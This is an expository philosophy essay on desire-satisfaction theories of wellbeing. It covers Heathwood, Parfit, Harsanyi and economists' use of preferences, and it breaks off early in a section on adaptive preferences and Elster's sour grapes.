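# Desire-satisfaction theories of wellbeing, and whether socially shaped or market-priced preferences can measure human needs

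## What does it mean to say that wellbeing is getting what you want?

Wellbeing, which philosophers also call welfare, is how well a person's life goes for that person. It covers what is good for someone in itself and excludes things that are good only because they lead to something else. Money is the usual example. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) describes wealth as valuable only as a means, and wellbeing as the end it ultimately serves.

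Wellbeing is what is good for someone, which is different from what is good in other ways. Roger Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Likewise, a gift to charity may be morally good whether or not it is good for the giver. Wellbeing can also be negative, as it is for someone in unending agony.

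Anyone who offers a theory of wellbeing has to explain which things make a life good for someone, and why. Most philosophers follow Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in sorting the answers into three groups, though there are rival classifications, including one in *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective theorists hold that some things, perhaps knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants them.

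The three theories tend to agree about what is good for someone in an ordinary life. If a woman has close friends, wants them and enjoys their company, all three imply that the friendships are good for her, and they differ only about why. They disagree about a contented recluse who neither wants company nor would enjoy it. An objective theorist with friendship on the list must say that she is missing something. A desire theorist has no grounds for saying so, unless solitude prevents her from getting something else she wants.

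### The simple theory

Heathwood's *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005) sets out the simplest desire theory in three theses. The theory is an actual-desire theory, meaning it counts the desires a person has rather than those she would have if she were wiser.

1. Every satisfied intrinsic desire is good in itself for the person who has it, and every frustrated one is bad in itself for her.
2. The amount of good equals the intensity of the satisfied desire. The amount of bad equals the intensity of the frustrated one.
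3. The wellbeing in a life, or in any stretch of it, is the sum of these amounts.

As a formula:

wellbeing = (total intensity of satisfied desires) − (total intensity of frustrated desires)

Suppose a woman wants three things for their own sake one afternoon: to finish a song she is writing (strength 8), to sit in the sun (strength 3) and to beat her brother at chess (strength 5). She finishes the song and sits in the sun, but loses the game. Her afternoon scores 8 + 3 − 5 = +6. If she had won, it would have scored +16. The difference is twice the strength of her desire to win, because winning would have removed a frustration and added a satisfaction. If she had not cared about chess, the score would have been +11. Giving up a desire that she could not satisfy would therefore have raised her score. This is the source of the worry about adaptive preferences, which are preferences shaped by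 the options available to a person.

The example's arithmetic works only if all three desires last equally long, because for Heathwood it also matters how long a person wants something while having it. Since a desire's intensity can change, Heathwood divides time into very short intervals, each with a single intensity.

In desire-satisfaction theories, a desire is satisfied when what the person wants to be so is so. The word "satisfaction" can mislead here, because in everyday English it names a feeling. If a woman wants her letter to reach her sister, its arrival satisfies her desire even if she never hears about it. If the letter is lost and a friend falsely assures her that it arrived, she will feel satisfied, but her desire will still be frustrated. This view has odd results when the desired events are remote from the person's life. Heathwood defends the simple theory against the objection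 that people often want what is bad for them, but he thinks it is probably false because of these remote cases. Some desire theorists also require the person to be aware of getting what she wants.

Nearly all desire theorists count only intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. In Heathwood's example, a person wants to turn on the CD player just to hear the Pixies. Only hearing the band benefits him. If pressing the button also counted, people could raise their wellbeing by reaching the same ends through longer chains of means, which is absurd. Heathwood's 2016 survey chapter, *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives a second example, in which a woman wants snow in the mountains only for the sake of her ski trip. She has to cancel, and then it snows, which does her no good. The chapter also describes a harder case. A father wants to see top grades on his son's report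 card, and getting them seems good for him, yet his desire may be merely instrumental. One could reply that he also wants his son to do well for its own sake and that the card is how he finds out, though it isn't obvious that this must be true of every such father.

Heathwood's version also requires that the person still have the desire when its object arrives. Someone who craves fame today but loses interest overnight, before becoming famous tomorrow, has not had a desire satisfied in the relevant sense. This condition is plausible in the case of a man who has wanted for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but wakes up that morning dreading it. His old desire lasted longer than his dread, but that is no reason to make him jump. The condition is harder to accept for wishes about what happens after one's death. If people must still want something when they get it, then carrying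 out a dead woman's instructions for her funeral cannot benefit her, however much she cared.

A desire theory must also say how satisfying single desires contributes to the wellbeing of a whole life. Thesis 3 adds them up. Parfit thought this was a mistake, and imagined offering to inject the reader with an addictive drug. The reader would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and Parfit would supply the doses for ever. Suppose that each day the craving has strength 9 and is satisfied, while a wish not to be an addict has strength 4 and is not. The total rises by 5 a day, or 1,825 a year. The summing theory therefore implies that the drug makes the reader considerably better off, but very few people would accept the offer.

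Parfit's remedy was to count only "global" desires, those about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. Someone who would prefer not to live as an addict is then worse off with the drug, even if they get the dose they want each morning. The two approaches can also differ in milder cases, since a person may prefer a life that contains fewer satisfied desires. But many people rarely think about their lives as a whole, and animals presumably never do, yet it is hard to believe that nothing is good or bad for them. Plant (2020), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that the life-satisfaction theories popular among social scientists are in fact this global desire theory. If so, life-satisfaction surveys come closer to Parfit's version than to Heathwood's sum.

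### From a sign of welfare to welfare itself

For most of its history, the idea that wellbeing is getting what you want had more critics than defenders. Callicles defends it in Plato's *Gorgias*, where Socrates sets out to refute him, and Augustine thought that Cicero had refuted it. Thomas Hobbes was more sympathetic. In *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that whatever a man desires is what he, for his part, calls good, and that nothing is good "simply or absolutely". Strictly, this is a claim about how people use the word "good", but if nothing is good absolutely, then things can only be good for someone, and Hobbes has tied that kind of good to desire.

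Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge utilitarian, took Hobbes's formula as a starting point in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, and gave the view what may be its first thorough examination. He began by narrowing it to what a man desires for itself and for himself, setting aside means and benevolence. He could then explain why people want champagne that they know will disagree with them. The drinker foresees the later effects but does not feel them in advance, and he will be more averse to them than he was ever keen on the drink, so a small satisfaction causes a larger frustration. Sidgwick was more troubled by the "Dead Sea apple", the thing that turns to dust and ashes in the eating, and concluded from it that what we desire is only our apparent good. A better candidate for our good is what we would desire if we had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it.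 Informed-desire theories, which count the desires a person would have if fully informed and thinking clearly, descend from that phrase. Sidgwick thought the definition intelligible but preferred one that included a dictate of reason.

The view took hold in the twentieth century, mostly among economists. William Stanley Jevons, writing in 1871, had been a hedonist, for whom "utility" meant the balance of pleasure over pain, which nobody could observe. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall accepted that desires cannot be measured directly either, but said economists could measure them indirectly by what a person will pay to satisfy them. A.C. Pigou, who founded welfare economics, kept the hedonist's idea of the goal, holding that the elements of welfare were states of consciousness. But he wanted to relate them to money, and he saw that he could do this only through desires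 and aversions.

Pigou therefore treated price as indirect evidence of welfare. What someone pays for a thing is evidence of how much she wants it, and how much she wants it is evidence of how much good it will do her. Either inference can fail, since she may want the thing badly but be too poor to pay for it, or buy it and get no joy from it.

Later economists stopped treating utility as a quantity of pleasure and began treating it as a mathematical summary of what a person prefers. (A preference is a comparative desire, for one thing over another.) In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), the economist and game theorist John Harsanyi describes this as a move from a "happiness theory" of utility to a "preference theory", which took place after Vilfredo Pareto and especially after John Hicks's work of 1939. He says the change appealed to economists because it let them drop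 an outdated psychology, on which people act only for pleasure, and work with choices, which anyone can observe. Decision theory was moving the same way. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey had stipulated that he would call the things a person ultimately desires "goods".

Those two reasons explain why preference is convenient for a science of behaviour, but neither gives us reason to think that satisfied preference is what makes a life go well. Pigou still had to worry about the gap between wanting something and benefiting from it. That gap closed because the word "utility" changed its meaning, not because anyone had shown that wanting and benefiting are the same.

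Harsanyi, unlike many of his colleagues, saw that identifying wellbeing with getting what you want needed a defence, and he tried to give one. His chapter in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982) sets out the principle of "preference autonomy", which says that in deciding what is good or bad for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". This principle is a claim about what welfare is, but the chapter also offers a way to measure the strength of a person's preferences from his choices among risks. Suppose a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the stake, but for the bet to make sense it must matter to him about a thousand times as much, perhaps because he badly needs a deposit on a car.

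Yet Harsanyi did not think that every choice shows what a person really prefers. He wanted welfare economics to use people's informed preferences, which he admitted are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. In admitting this, he gave up much of what had drawn economists to preferences.

### Why believe it?

The most direct argument comes from the philosopher Peter Railton, whom Heathwood quotes as holding that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with what that person would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". It is hard to see how something could benefit a person if it doesn't appeal to her and never will. Wanting something is the clearest case of finding it attractive, so a person's good seems to be connected to her desires.

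I think most readers will feel the pull of this, but it proves less than desire theorists need. -->

Railton's demand is that something can be good for a person only if it appeals to her, which leaves open how good it is for her. Sen and Williams make a similar distinction about moral importance in their introduction. One can hold that a thing matters only if somebody desires it without holding that it matters exactly as much as somebody desires it. Likewise, someone could believe that friendship is good for people only when they want it, but that how good it is depends on the friendship. Crisp's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes hybrid theories of this kind, which meet Railton's demand as well as a desire theory does. His proviso that the person be rational and aware also allows a theory to use informed desires instead of actual ones.

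Another argument for desire theories starts from naturalism, the view that the world contains only facts that the sciences could in principle study. Facts about value seem hard to fit into this view. But if being good for someone just is being desired by her, they do fit, because what a person wants is a psychological fact. This gives some reason to prefer desire theories to objective theories, though philosophers dispute how much. It gives no reason to prefer them to hedonism, since pleasure is as natural as desire.

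Many people are drawn to desire theories by respect for individual judgement. Objective theorists seem to tell others what is good for them, which Harsanyi's principle rules out. But the value of letting people choose gives desire theories rather little support over objective ones, because we can leave a person free to run her own life while thinking that she runs it badly. Crisp points out that someone can consistently combine an elitist view of the good life with a strict ban on paternalism, as John Stuart Mill came close to doing. An objective theorist can also count autonomy as one of the things that are good for people.

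Desire theories do better against hedonism. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give its user any experiences she liked for the rest of her life, such as writing a great novel, with no inkling that none of it was real. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, and if he is right, pleasant experience cannot be all that matters. A desire theorist can explain the mistake by saying that the user wanted to write a novel and gets only the experience of writing one, so her desire goes unmet. Harsanyi similarly argues that people want actual success and love, and do not want to live in a fool's paradise, even one they could never tell from the real thing. He adds that parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, rather than themselves. But someone whose only intrinsic desires were for certain experiences would lose nothing by plugging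 in, and a desire theorist has to say that the machine is good for her.

Desire theorists can also try to explain why the friends, knowledge and pleasure on their rivals' lists look like universal goods, by pointing out that nearly everyone wants them. An old objection, which Crisp traces to Aristotle and finds persuasive, is that we want to write a great novel because we think it would be a good thing to do, so desire theorists have the explanation backwards. The objection is strong for novels but weaker for something like a football match. Harsanyi observes that a fan is pleased by a victory because he wanted his team to win, and nothing about the victory need have made it worth wanting beforehand. If the win is good for him at all, his wanting it seems to be the reason. Perhaps desire explains only some of what is good for us, but that would already be a hybrid theory.

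### The theory and the measure

Heathwood's three theses include no method for finding out that a desire has strength 8. That requires a measure, such as a choice, a price or a survey answer, and the measure can be poor even if the theory is true. Harsanyi mentions people who wash their hands compulsively. Their behaviour is to some extent voluntary but runs against what they really prefer, so an observer who inferred their desires from their conduct would get them wrong. Prices can mislead too. If two people want the same coat equally badly and one of them is rich, the rich one will offer more for it. Willingness to pay is therefore a doubtful guide to how much each would benefit, and a desire theorist can fully accept this criticism.

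Pigou used desire as evidence of welfare, although he did not believe that welfare consisted in satisfied desire. Refuting the desire-satisfaction theory therefore does not show that preferences are useless as data about welfare.

An objection is to the theory itself, rather than to how we measure desires, if it would remain even if we knew exactly what a person wanted for its own sake, how strongly she wanted it, and whether she got it. With that knowledge, the complaint about the rich buyer would disappear, because it is only about measurement, but the complaint about a woman who has learned to want very little, and gets it, would remain. Some complaints can be of either kind, depending on the details. If an advertisement leads a man to buy a gadget he never cared for, his purchase is bad evidence of his desires. If the advertisement makes him want the gadget, and he still wants it after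 it arrives, his purchase is accurate evidence, and a critic who denies that he is better off has to dispute the theory.

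## Which desires would have to count?

The simple theory counts every intrinsic desire a person actually has, however little she knows about its object. Most philosophers who like the general idea have wanted to restrict it, because satisfying some desires doesn't seem to do anyone any good. But each restriction tends to exclude desires that plainly matter along with the ones that don't.

### Desires based on ignorance

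Heathwood gives the example of a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river, not knowing that the water is polluted and will make him sick. Counting only intrinsic desires doesn't remove the problem, since he wants to quench his thirst for its own sake. The usual remedy is an informed-desire theory, on which what is good for him is what he would want if he knew and vividly appreciated all the facts except those about what is good. Including those facts would make the theory circular. If he knew about the pollution, he presumably wouldn't drink the water.

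But a person's better-informed self may have very different tastes. The philosopher James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, accepts that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but says "you would do me no favour by giving me caviar now". The actual Griffin would have to eat it with an untrained palate. Railton's proviso that the person be rational and aware may technically allow this result. Still, someone who can't stand caviar can fairly ask why his better-informed self's desire for it should bear on his own wellbeing.

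Railton responds by treating the informed self as an adviser. On this view, what is good for Griffin is what a fully informed Griffin would want the actual, uninformed Griffin to get. The adviser loves caviar but knows that the actual Griffin doesn't, so he recommends something else.

This works only if the adviser is kind. Heathwood points out that he might despise his ignorant counterpart, and think "If I'm ever that ignorant and uncultivated, then shoot me." The philosopher Richard Arneson considers an adviser whose only aim is to advance the advisee's wellbeing, but this makes the account circular, because it defines her wellbeing as whatever she would be given by someone who wanted her to have wellbeing. One could try to avoid this by appealing to the adviser's self-interest, and telling him that he is about to lose his knowledge and live the advisee's life himself. But that wouldn't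 change the mind of an adviser who would rather be shot than live that way.

Heathwood thinks the simple theory never needed these repairs. Suppose the man's thirst has strength 6, and the illness would frustrate other desires, such as not to vomit and to go hiking tomorrow, with a total strength of 20. Drinking then scores 6 − 20 = −14 and staying thirsty scores −6, so the simple theory already implies that he would be better off not drinking. It also implies that quenching his thirst is good in itself, which is much easier to accept once we set aside the after-effects. For the first few minutes after the drink, before any sickness, his life is going better than it would have if he had stayed thirsty. Heathwood treats fear of the dentist in the same way. Avoiding the drill is usually bad for people because of the toothache that follows, but a man who was going to die right after his appointment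 anyway would be better off skipping it.

This seems right about the river, and it doesn't depend on guessing what the man would want if he knew more, since a thirsty enough man might crave the water anyway. But it can't help with desires that cause no later trouble. John Rawls imagined a gifted man whose only aim is to count blades of grass. He is missing no facts, so informing him may change nothing, and idealisers who assume that it must change something may be tacitly relying on the idea that grass-counting isn't worth wanting. Heathwood accepts that the grass-counter is well off if he keeps getting what he wants. He explains our unease by saying that we also judge lives by excellence and achievement, which this life lacks. An objective theorist will answer that the waste of talent is a loss to the man himself. This disagreement is between desire theories and objective ones, so it gives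 no support to informed desires over actual ones.

### Wanting and being attracted

A better reason to leave some desires out is that the word "desire" covers two different states. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, borrows a case from the philosopher Justin Gosling. Gosling has worked all morning and longs for a walk in the country. As he gets up, a note arrives from a deeply depressed acquaintance asking him to come round, and he reluctantly goes. He chose freely, so in one sense going was what he wanted most, but in another sense he didn't want to go at all.

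Heathwood distinguishes behavioural desire from genuine attraction. A person with a behavioural desire for something is disposed to try to bring it about, and anyone who does a thing voluntarily wanted to do it in this sense. A person who is genuinely attracted to something finds it appealing, feels at least some enthusiasm for it and tends to view it with pleasure. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction matters for wellbeing.

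This changes what a desire theorist can say about Parfit's example of an addictive drug, which the addict craves and injects every day. Parfit stipulates that neither the craving nor the injection is pleasant. The addict therefore seems disposed to inject without finding anything attractive in it, rather like a man imagined by Warren Quinn, whose odd state makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. If only attraction counts, neither man gains anything by getting what he "wants". Parfit adds that the craving would become extremely painful after an hour without the drug, and no doubt the addict is averse to that. But he would never have faced that pain without the addiction, so escaping it doesn't leave him better off than he was before he became addicted.

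If the daily dose does appeal to him, Heathwood accepts that the drug benefits him, but argues that this is less strange than it sounds. The drug is free and harmless, and the dose never has to rise, so giving it to someone is more like introducing him to a new food or hobby. Some readers will still refuse the injection, which is consistent with Heathwood's theory if the thought of being an addict repels them strongly enough.

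The distinction also explains why a smoker who has just quit has a terrible month, although at every moment he does what he most wants in the behavioural sense. And it deals with a case of Fred Feldman's. A woman called Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and she agrees. She would pay more to avoid being eaten by one than to get almost anything she wants that day. Her desire is satisfied, but she is no better off than if she had never had the thought, because she knows there is no danger and feels nothing about it.

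Lois's case also matters for measurement, because if attraction is what counts, even a complete and accurate record of someone's choices leaves out part of what we need to know. Judged by his choices alone, Gosling's visit would look like the high point of his afternoon. Choices also tend to show only how someone ranks options, while the simple theory adds up amounts.

Requiring attraction may seem to exclude too much. Suppose a perfectly calm being has goals but finds nothing appealing, and it wins a game of chess it was trying to win. Some people think the win is good for it. Heathwood suspects they are picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who does care about things and even cries. A being that didn't care about anything would be more like IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which is not bothered if it loses. Philosophers who think that achieving one's aims is good in itself won't be persuaded,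 but they have to explain why Quinn's man doesn't benefit each time he switches on a radio.

Attraction may even replace intrinsic desire, which desire theorists usually use to decide which desires count. The father who longs to see top grades on his son's report card is certainly attracted to them, whether or not he wants them for their own sake, and Heathwood now doubts that the theory needs to count only intrinsic desires.

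### Does a person have to know?

In Parfit's other famous case, he meets a stranger with what people believe is a fatal disease, feels for him and strongly hopes that he will be cured. They never meet again, and years later the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. The simple theory implies that the cure makes Parfit's own life go better, provided he still hopes for it. That is hard to believe, and switching to attraction doesn't help, because the hope was heartfelt.

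Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that cannot happen at a time when the person does not exist. The stranger could be cured whether or not Parfit was alive, so Parfit's desire for the cure doesn't count. But this also excludes a football team's victory, which a fan may want as much as anything in her own life. Heathwood suggests that the cure is irrelevant to Parfit because he never finds out about it. If a letter told him of the cure, it would be natural to say that the news was good for him too. Likewise, a fan who watches her team win benefits.

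The standard objection to an awareness requirement is the undetected affair. Someone who is desperate for her husband to be faithful, and wrongly believes that he is, seems to have been harmed. The force of the objection depends on the version of the requirement. If believing that one has what one wants is enough, then she is as well off as a woman with a faithful husband, and a user of Nozick's experience machine who thinks she has written a novel is as well off as someone who has. Desire theory would then lose its main advantage over hedonism. But a theory can require both that the desire is satisfied and that the person is aware of it. The deceived wife then lacks a benefit that the other woman has, and so does the machine's user. On this version, the affair still can't be bad for her in itself, apart from the benefit she lacks.

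Mariqueo-Russell, in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* (2023), gives good reasons not to limit the theory to desires that people consciously feel. Such a limit would require people to be aware of wanting something, which is different from being aware of getting it. Someone who forgets to pay off a credit card still wants to avoid the fine. Most people with a job want to keep it, but don't feel that desire until they hear a rumour of redundancies. If only felt desires counted, the theory would rarely count our desires for things we already have. Feelings can also exaggerate a desire, as when a smoker who badly wants to stay off cigarettes gives in to a passing urge.

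So dormant desires should count, at least when a reminder would bring them to mind. This fits Heathwood's view if attraction can be a standing tendency to find something appealing as well as an episode of enthusiasm. The difficult cases are desires that no reminder would bring to mind.

### People who seem to want nothing

Severe depression can take away both the motivation to pursue things and the pleasure of getting them. In 2017 the philosopher Ian Tully argued that this is a serious problem for desire theories. If a depressed woman no longer wants anything, she has no desires to satisfy or frustrate, so these theories put her wellbeing at zero, when it is surely below zero.

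Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, replies that many depressed people haven't stopped wanting things. The philosopher Steven Swartzer reports the testimony of a man who knew that his son's wedding would be hard for him and had electroshock therapy to prepare for it. When the day came he couldn't get out of bed, and he said that it broke his heart. It would be perverse to tell him that he hadn't really wanted to go, even though his behaviour alone would suggest that he preferred to stay in bed. His depression left the desire in place but stopped it from moving him to act, so the desire theory implies that its frustration was bad for him.

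Mariqueo-Russell also points out that people often want to enjoy things as well as have them. If a depressed man wants to enjoy his favourite meal but gets no pleasure from eating it, his desire is unsatisfied. To explain the remaining cases, Mariqueo-Russell appeals to self-destructive desires and to the future desires that a depressed person never gets to form and satisfy.

This leaves people who feel nothing at all. Yu (2025), in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, argues that the objection has force only for this "affectless" depression, and that even here the person plausibly still has desires. On this view, desires are dispositions to act or feel in certain ways, and frustrating them is bad for her even while depression masks them. Sleep, similarly, doesn't seem to wipe out what we want. Tully had already objected that if masked desires exist, satisfying them ought to do some good,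 yet cooking for someone in this state does her none. Mariqueo-Russell's answer about enjoyment works for the cooking example, but less well for a mother's wish that her daughter be happy, which isn't a wish to enjoy anything. If the daughter is happy and the mother knows it but feels nothing, Yu's approach seems to imply that the mother benefits.

A desire theorist could instead accept that affectless depression is not bad in itself and say that it is terrible because of the life it displaces. A woman who loses years of satisfied desires to it is much worse off than she would have been, but on this view her wellbeing is not below zero. Anyone confident that it is below zero has a reason to doubt the theory.

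### Desires that change

Suppose a man once wanted to skydive on his birthday but now dreads the jump. On the simple theory, his old wish doesn't count. R. M. Hare similarly counted only people's present desires about the present and their future desires about the future. But Heathwood notes that if the man stays on the ground and regrets it for years, forcing himself to jump might have been good for him, because of the desires he would later have about that day.

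Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, argues that desires about the past should count and that lapsed desires about the future should not. Helen sang karaoke well as a student, without caring whether she was any good. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and wants it to be true that she sang well back then. Gary, at twenty-one, longs to live in Japan. He loses interest in his late twenties, and at thirty his employer sends him there. Choo's intuition is that Helen benefits, at fifty, and that Gary never does. Rival theories give different answers:

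| When does a person benefit? | Helen | Gary |
|---|---|---|
| When she has the desire | at fifty | at twenty-one |
| When the desired thing happens | as a student | at thirty |
| At whichever time comes later | at fifty | at thirty |
| At the two times taken together | both times jointly | both times jointly |
| Only if the two times coincide | never | never |
| Choo's view | at fifty | never |

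Choo supports this with two principles. A person does not benefit at a time when she lacks the relevant desire, and she does not benefit until everything the benefit depends on has happened. By the time Gary was in Japan at thirty, he had lost the desire he had at twenty-one, so he could not benefit at any time. Helen has the desire at fifty, after the singing has happened, so both principles allow her to benefit then.

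In *Present Desire Satisfaction and Past Well-Being* (2013), Bruckner takes the opposite view of Gary and holds that satisfying a lost desire benefits the past self who had it. Later events can change how we describe earlier ones, since a shooting becomes a killing only if the victim dies. Choo replies that if the outcome can lie in the future, the desire should be able to as well. This would absurdly imply that a woman who wants in 2025 to be pregnant in 2026, and is, already had a satisfied desire in 1999.

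Choo admits that not everyone shares both intuitions, and the one about Helen is shakier. She never learns how well she sang. If she were delighted by an old recording that turned up, it would be much easier to agree that the good singing was now good for her, which suggests that awareness is part of what matters. Benefits might also become too easy to get, since a person could satisfy more desires by coming to want the past to have gone exactly as it did. Counting only genuine attraction limits this, because most people can't become enthusiastic at will about things like their old bus timetables.

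Even while a desire lasts, its strength can vary. Mariqueo-Russell contrasts a driver's furious wish to shout at another motorist with a moderate wish, held for years, to finish writing a book. If only a desire's strength at the moment it is satisfied counts, shouting may do the driver more good than finishing the book. Finishing the book would also do her less good if her enthusiasm dipped as she typed the last word. Heathwood's method of dividing time into instants makes the problem worse. With instants of one second, playing a ninety-minute football match satisfies 5,400 desires in a row, while reaching the summit of Everest satisfies one.

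Mariqueo-Russell's solution is to use a desire's average strength over its whole life and to give extra weight to desires that last:

benefit = average strength × weight for duration

The weight rises with time but by less and less, so that an old, weak desire can't outweigh every new one. If the urge to shout has a strength of 9 and a weight of 1, it scores 9. If the wish to finish the book has an average strength of 4 and a weight of 3, it scores 12 and counts for more.

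The formula implies that postponing a satisfaction can make it more valuable. Mariqueo-Russell accepts this for something like climbing Everest, which may become part of who a person is. In the case of thirst, waiting frustrates the desire, which cancels the gain. A harder problem is that a desire that has grown from weak to strong counts for as much as one that has faded from strong to weak. Suppose a student has wanted for ten years to be a surgeon but has almost stopped caring by the day she qualifies. The formula values her success by the average strength of her desire over the decade. Mariqueo-Russell says that growing desires usually feel better to satisfy, and that people have a standing desire for such feelings. That explains part of the difference, but it is still odd to give her old enthusiasm so much weight in judging what is good for her now. Duration probably matters somehow,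 but averaging over the whole life of a desire looks like the wrong way to include it.

### Desires about a whole life

Parfit responded to the drug example by counting only global desires. Heathwood shows that this makes self-sacrifice hard to explain. Suppose you divert a runaway trolley away from five workers and onto yourself because you think their lives matter as much as yours. You prefer the life that ends there, so a global theory seems to imply that it is the best life for you and that you made no sacrifice. A theory that adds up satisfied desires avoids this result, because dying deprives you of all the satisfactions you would have had later. If counting only desires that involve attraction can handle the drug example, the main reason for counting only global desires no longer applies.

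Plant raises a different objection. He holds that the global theory is the same as a life-satisfaction theory, which makes each person the authority on how well her life is going. If she decides that it is going perfectly, then it is, so she could raise her wellbeing just by changing her standard.

Plant considers whether an extra rule could stop people from raising their wellbeing just by judging their lives against an easier standard. L. W. Sumner, who defends a life-satisfaction theory, requires a person's verdict on her life to be informed and free from manipulation. But a well-informed woman could freely adopt the standard that her life is perfect so long as Paris is the capital of France. Rejecting that standard as silly would mean telling her what her life ought to contain, which the theory was supposed to avoid.

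This objection is strong against the view that wellbeing is a verdict on one's life, but weaker against desire theories. A person can announce a new standard at any time, but she can't decide this afternoon to stop wanting children and be wholly content that Paris is in France. Plant invites readers who doubt that the two theories are identical to look for an objection that applies to only one of them, and this seems to be one. It is also a reason to be cautious about survey answers, because someone's rating of her life can change when her standard does, even if she is no closer to getting anything she wants. However, a desire theorist can't rule out that wants themselves will shift slowly under pressure.

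Plant's other objection applies to both. A dog has no view of its life as a whole, so on a global theory its wellbeing is undefined rather than zero, and setting fire to it can't make it worse off. Having one theory for humans and another for animals doesn't work either, because somewhere in our ancestry there would have to be a parent and child with nearly identical minds whose good consisted in completely different things.

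### Feelings instead of satisfaction

In *Desire, Aversion, and Welfare* (*Analysis*, online November 2025, print April 2026), Fanciullo argues that desire matters to wellbeing because of how it makes us feel, which suggests that all of these restrictions miss the point. He argues against a newer form of desire theory, which holds that the only basic good is getting what one desires and the only basic bad is getting what one is averse to.

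Fanciullo begins with the feelings that go with desire and aversion. Someone who wants a delicious meal will feel joy if she thinks she is getting it and disappointment if she thinks she isn't. Someone averse to missing her flight will feel anxiety if she thinks she is missing it and relief if she thinks she has made it. These feelings depend on how things appear to her. He then asks us to compare a day spent staring at a wall without emotion with days filled entirely with one of these feelings. Days of joy or relief seem better than the day at the wall, and days of disappointment or anxiety seem worse.

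On the desire theory that Fanciullo attacks, disappointment can be bad for someone only because she is averse to it. Since she is aware of her disappointment, she is aware of getting something she is averse to, and by the account just given this should make her anxious. But people who learn that there will be no pizza tonight don't usually feel anxious as well as disappointed. Anxiety is also bad, so its badness needs a further aversion, which brings further anxiety, and so on without end.

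The weak step is the claim that being averse to a present feeling must produce a second one. Anxiety is mostly about what may be coming. Someone who hates the disappointment she feels now may simply be having an experience that is unpleasant because she dislikes it. Fanciullo allows for something close to this in a footnote. He says a desire theory might survive if feeling joy or relief just is experiencing one's desires as satisfied or one's aversions as avoided, because then no second desire is needed to explain why the feeling is good. He also says his argument falls far short of establishing hedonism.

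It also doesn't show that desire satisfaction is irrelevant. The theory he attacks holds that satisfied desires are the *only* basic good, so it would be false if pleasant feelings were also a basic good. Someone persuaded by his example of the four days could still think that the wife with the faithful husband is better off than the deceived wife who feels the same. That person would hold a hybrid theory, in which pleasant feelings and satisfied desires are both basic goods.

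### The strongest version

If we set aside where desires come from, the most defensible desire theory is probably Heathwood's attraction theory with an awareness requirement added. It sums a person's actual desires over her life, but counts only genuine attractions and aversions. A person benefits when she has what she wants, knows she has it and still finds it appealing. The theory has sensible implications for the cases of the river, the drug and the stranger, and it doesn't require an adviser. It also applies to dogs, which can find things attractive without having a life plan.

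The theory still has trouble accounting for people who feel nothing at all, it has no satisfactory rule for weighting long-held desires, and it implies that the grass-counter is well off. These are real problems, though perhaps no worse than those of its rivals. The theory is also much harder to apply than the one economists adopted, since neither a purchase nor a considered choice shows how much a thing appeals to the person who chose it. And because wellbeing on this theory depends only on whether a person is attracted to what she has, a woman who has come to love a narrow life because no other was open to her counts as doing well.

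## What are adaptive preferences, and what is the evidence for them?

The modern debate about people who come to love limited lives starts from La Fontaine's fable of the fox and the grapes. A nearly starving fox wants the ripe grapes high on a trellis but can't reach them, so he says they are too green and fit only for louts. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable to raise a problem for utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by the welfare they produce. Elster asks why the satisfaction of people's wants should determine what is just, or what society should choose, if the available options have already shaped those wants.

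Suppose a village shares out its grapes according to who wants them. The fox says he doesn't want any, so he gets none, and a utilitarian who equates welfare with satisfied wants sees no loss in leaving him out. But the fox lost interest only because he was convinced he would never get any. The villagers would be justifying their decision by a preference he formed because he expected that decision. Elster's earlier chapter, *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, raises the same problem for every variety of utilitarianism.

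In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster calls this process adaptive preference formation, and the preferences it produces adaptive preferences. Whether the fox would be better off with the grapes is a separate question from how his preference changed and how often people's preferences change in the same way.

### Sour grapes and character planning

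Ingrid Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, explains Elster's mechanism in terms of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash. The fox wants the grapes but believes he can't have them, which is painful. He can't bring the grapes within reach, so he relieves the pain by ceasing to want them, without noticing that he is doing so. He is sincere when he says he isn't interested in the grapes.

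People can also change their wants on purpose, which Elster calls character planning. A dancer with a bad knee might overcome her longing for the stage by staying away from theatres for a year and immersing herself in teaching. Like the fox, she no longer wants what she can't have, but she knows how and why she changed her desire.

An epigraph to Elster's chapter, from the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, points to another difference between the fox and the dancer. Kolm remarks that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if he hadn't reached it through an illusion about the grapes. The dancer needs no such illusion, since she can go on believing that performing is wonderful. Elster also quotes the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer for the serenity to accept what we can't change and the wisdom to tell it apart from what we can. The fox gives up on the grapes without asking whether he could reach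 them some other way.

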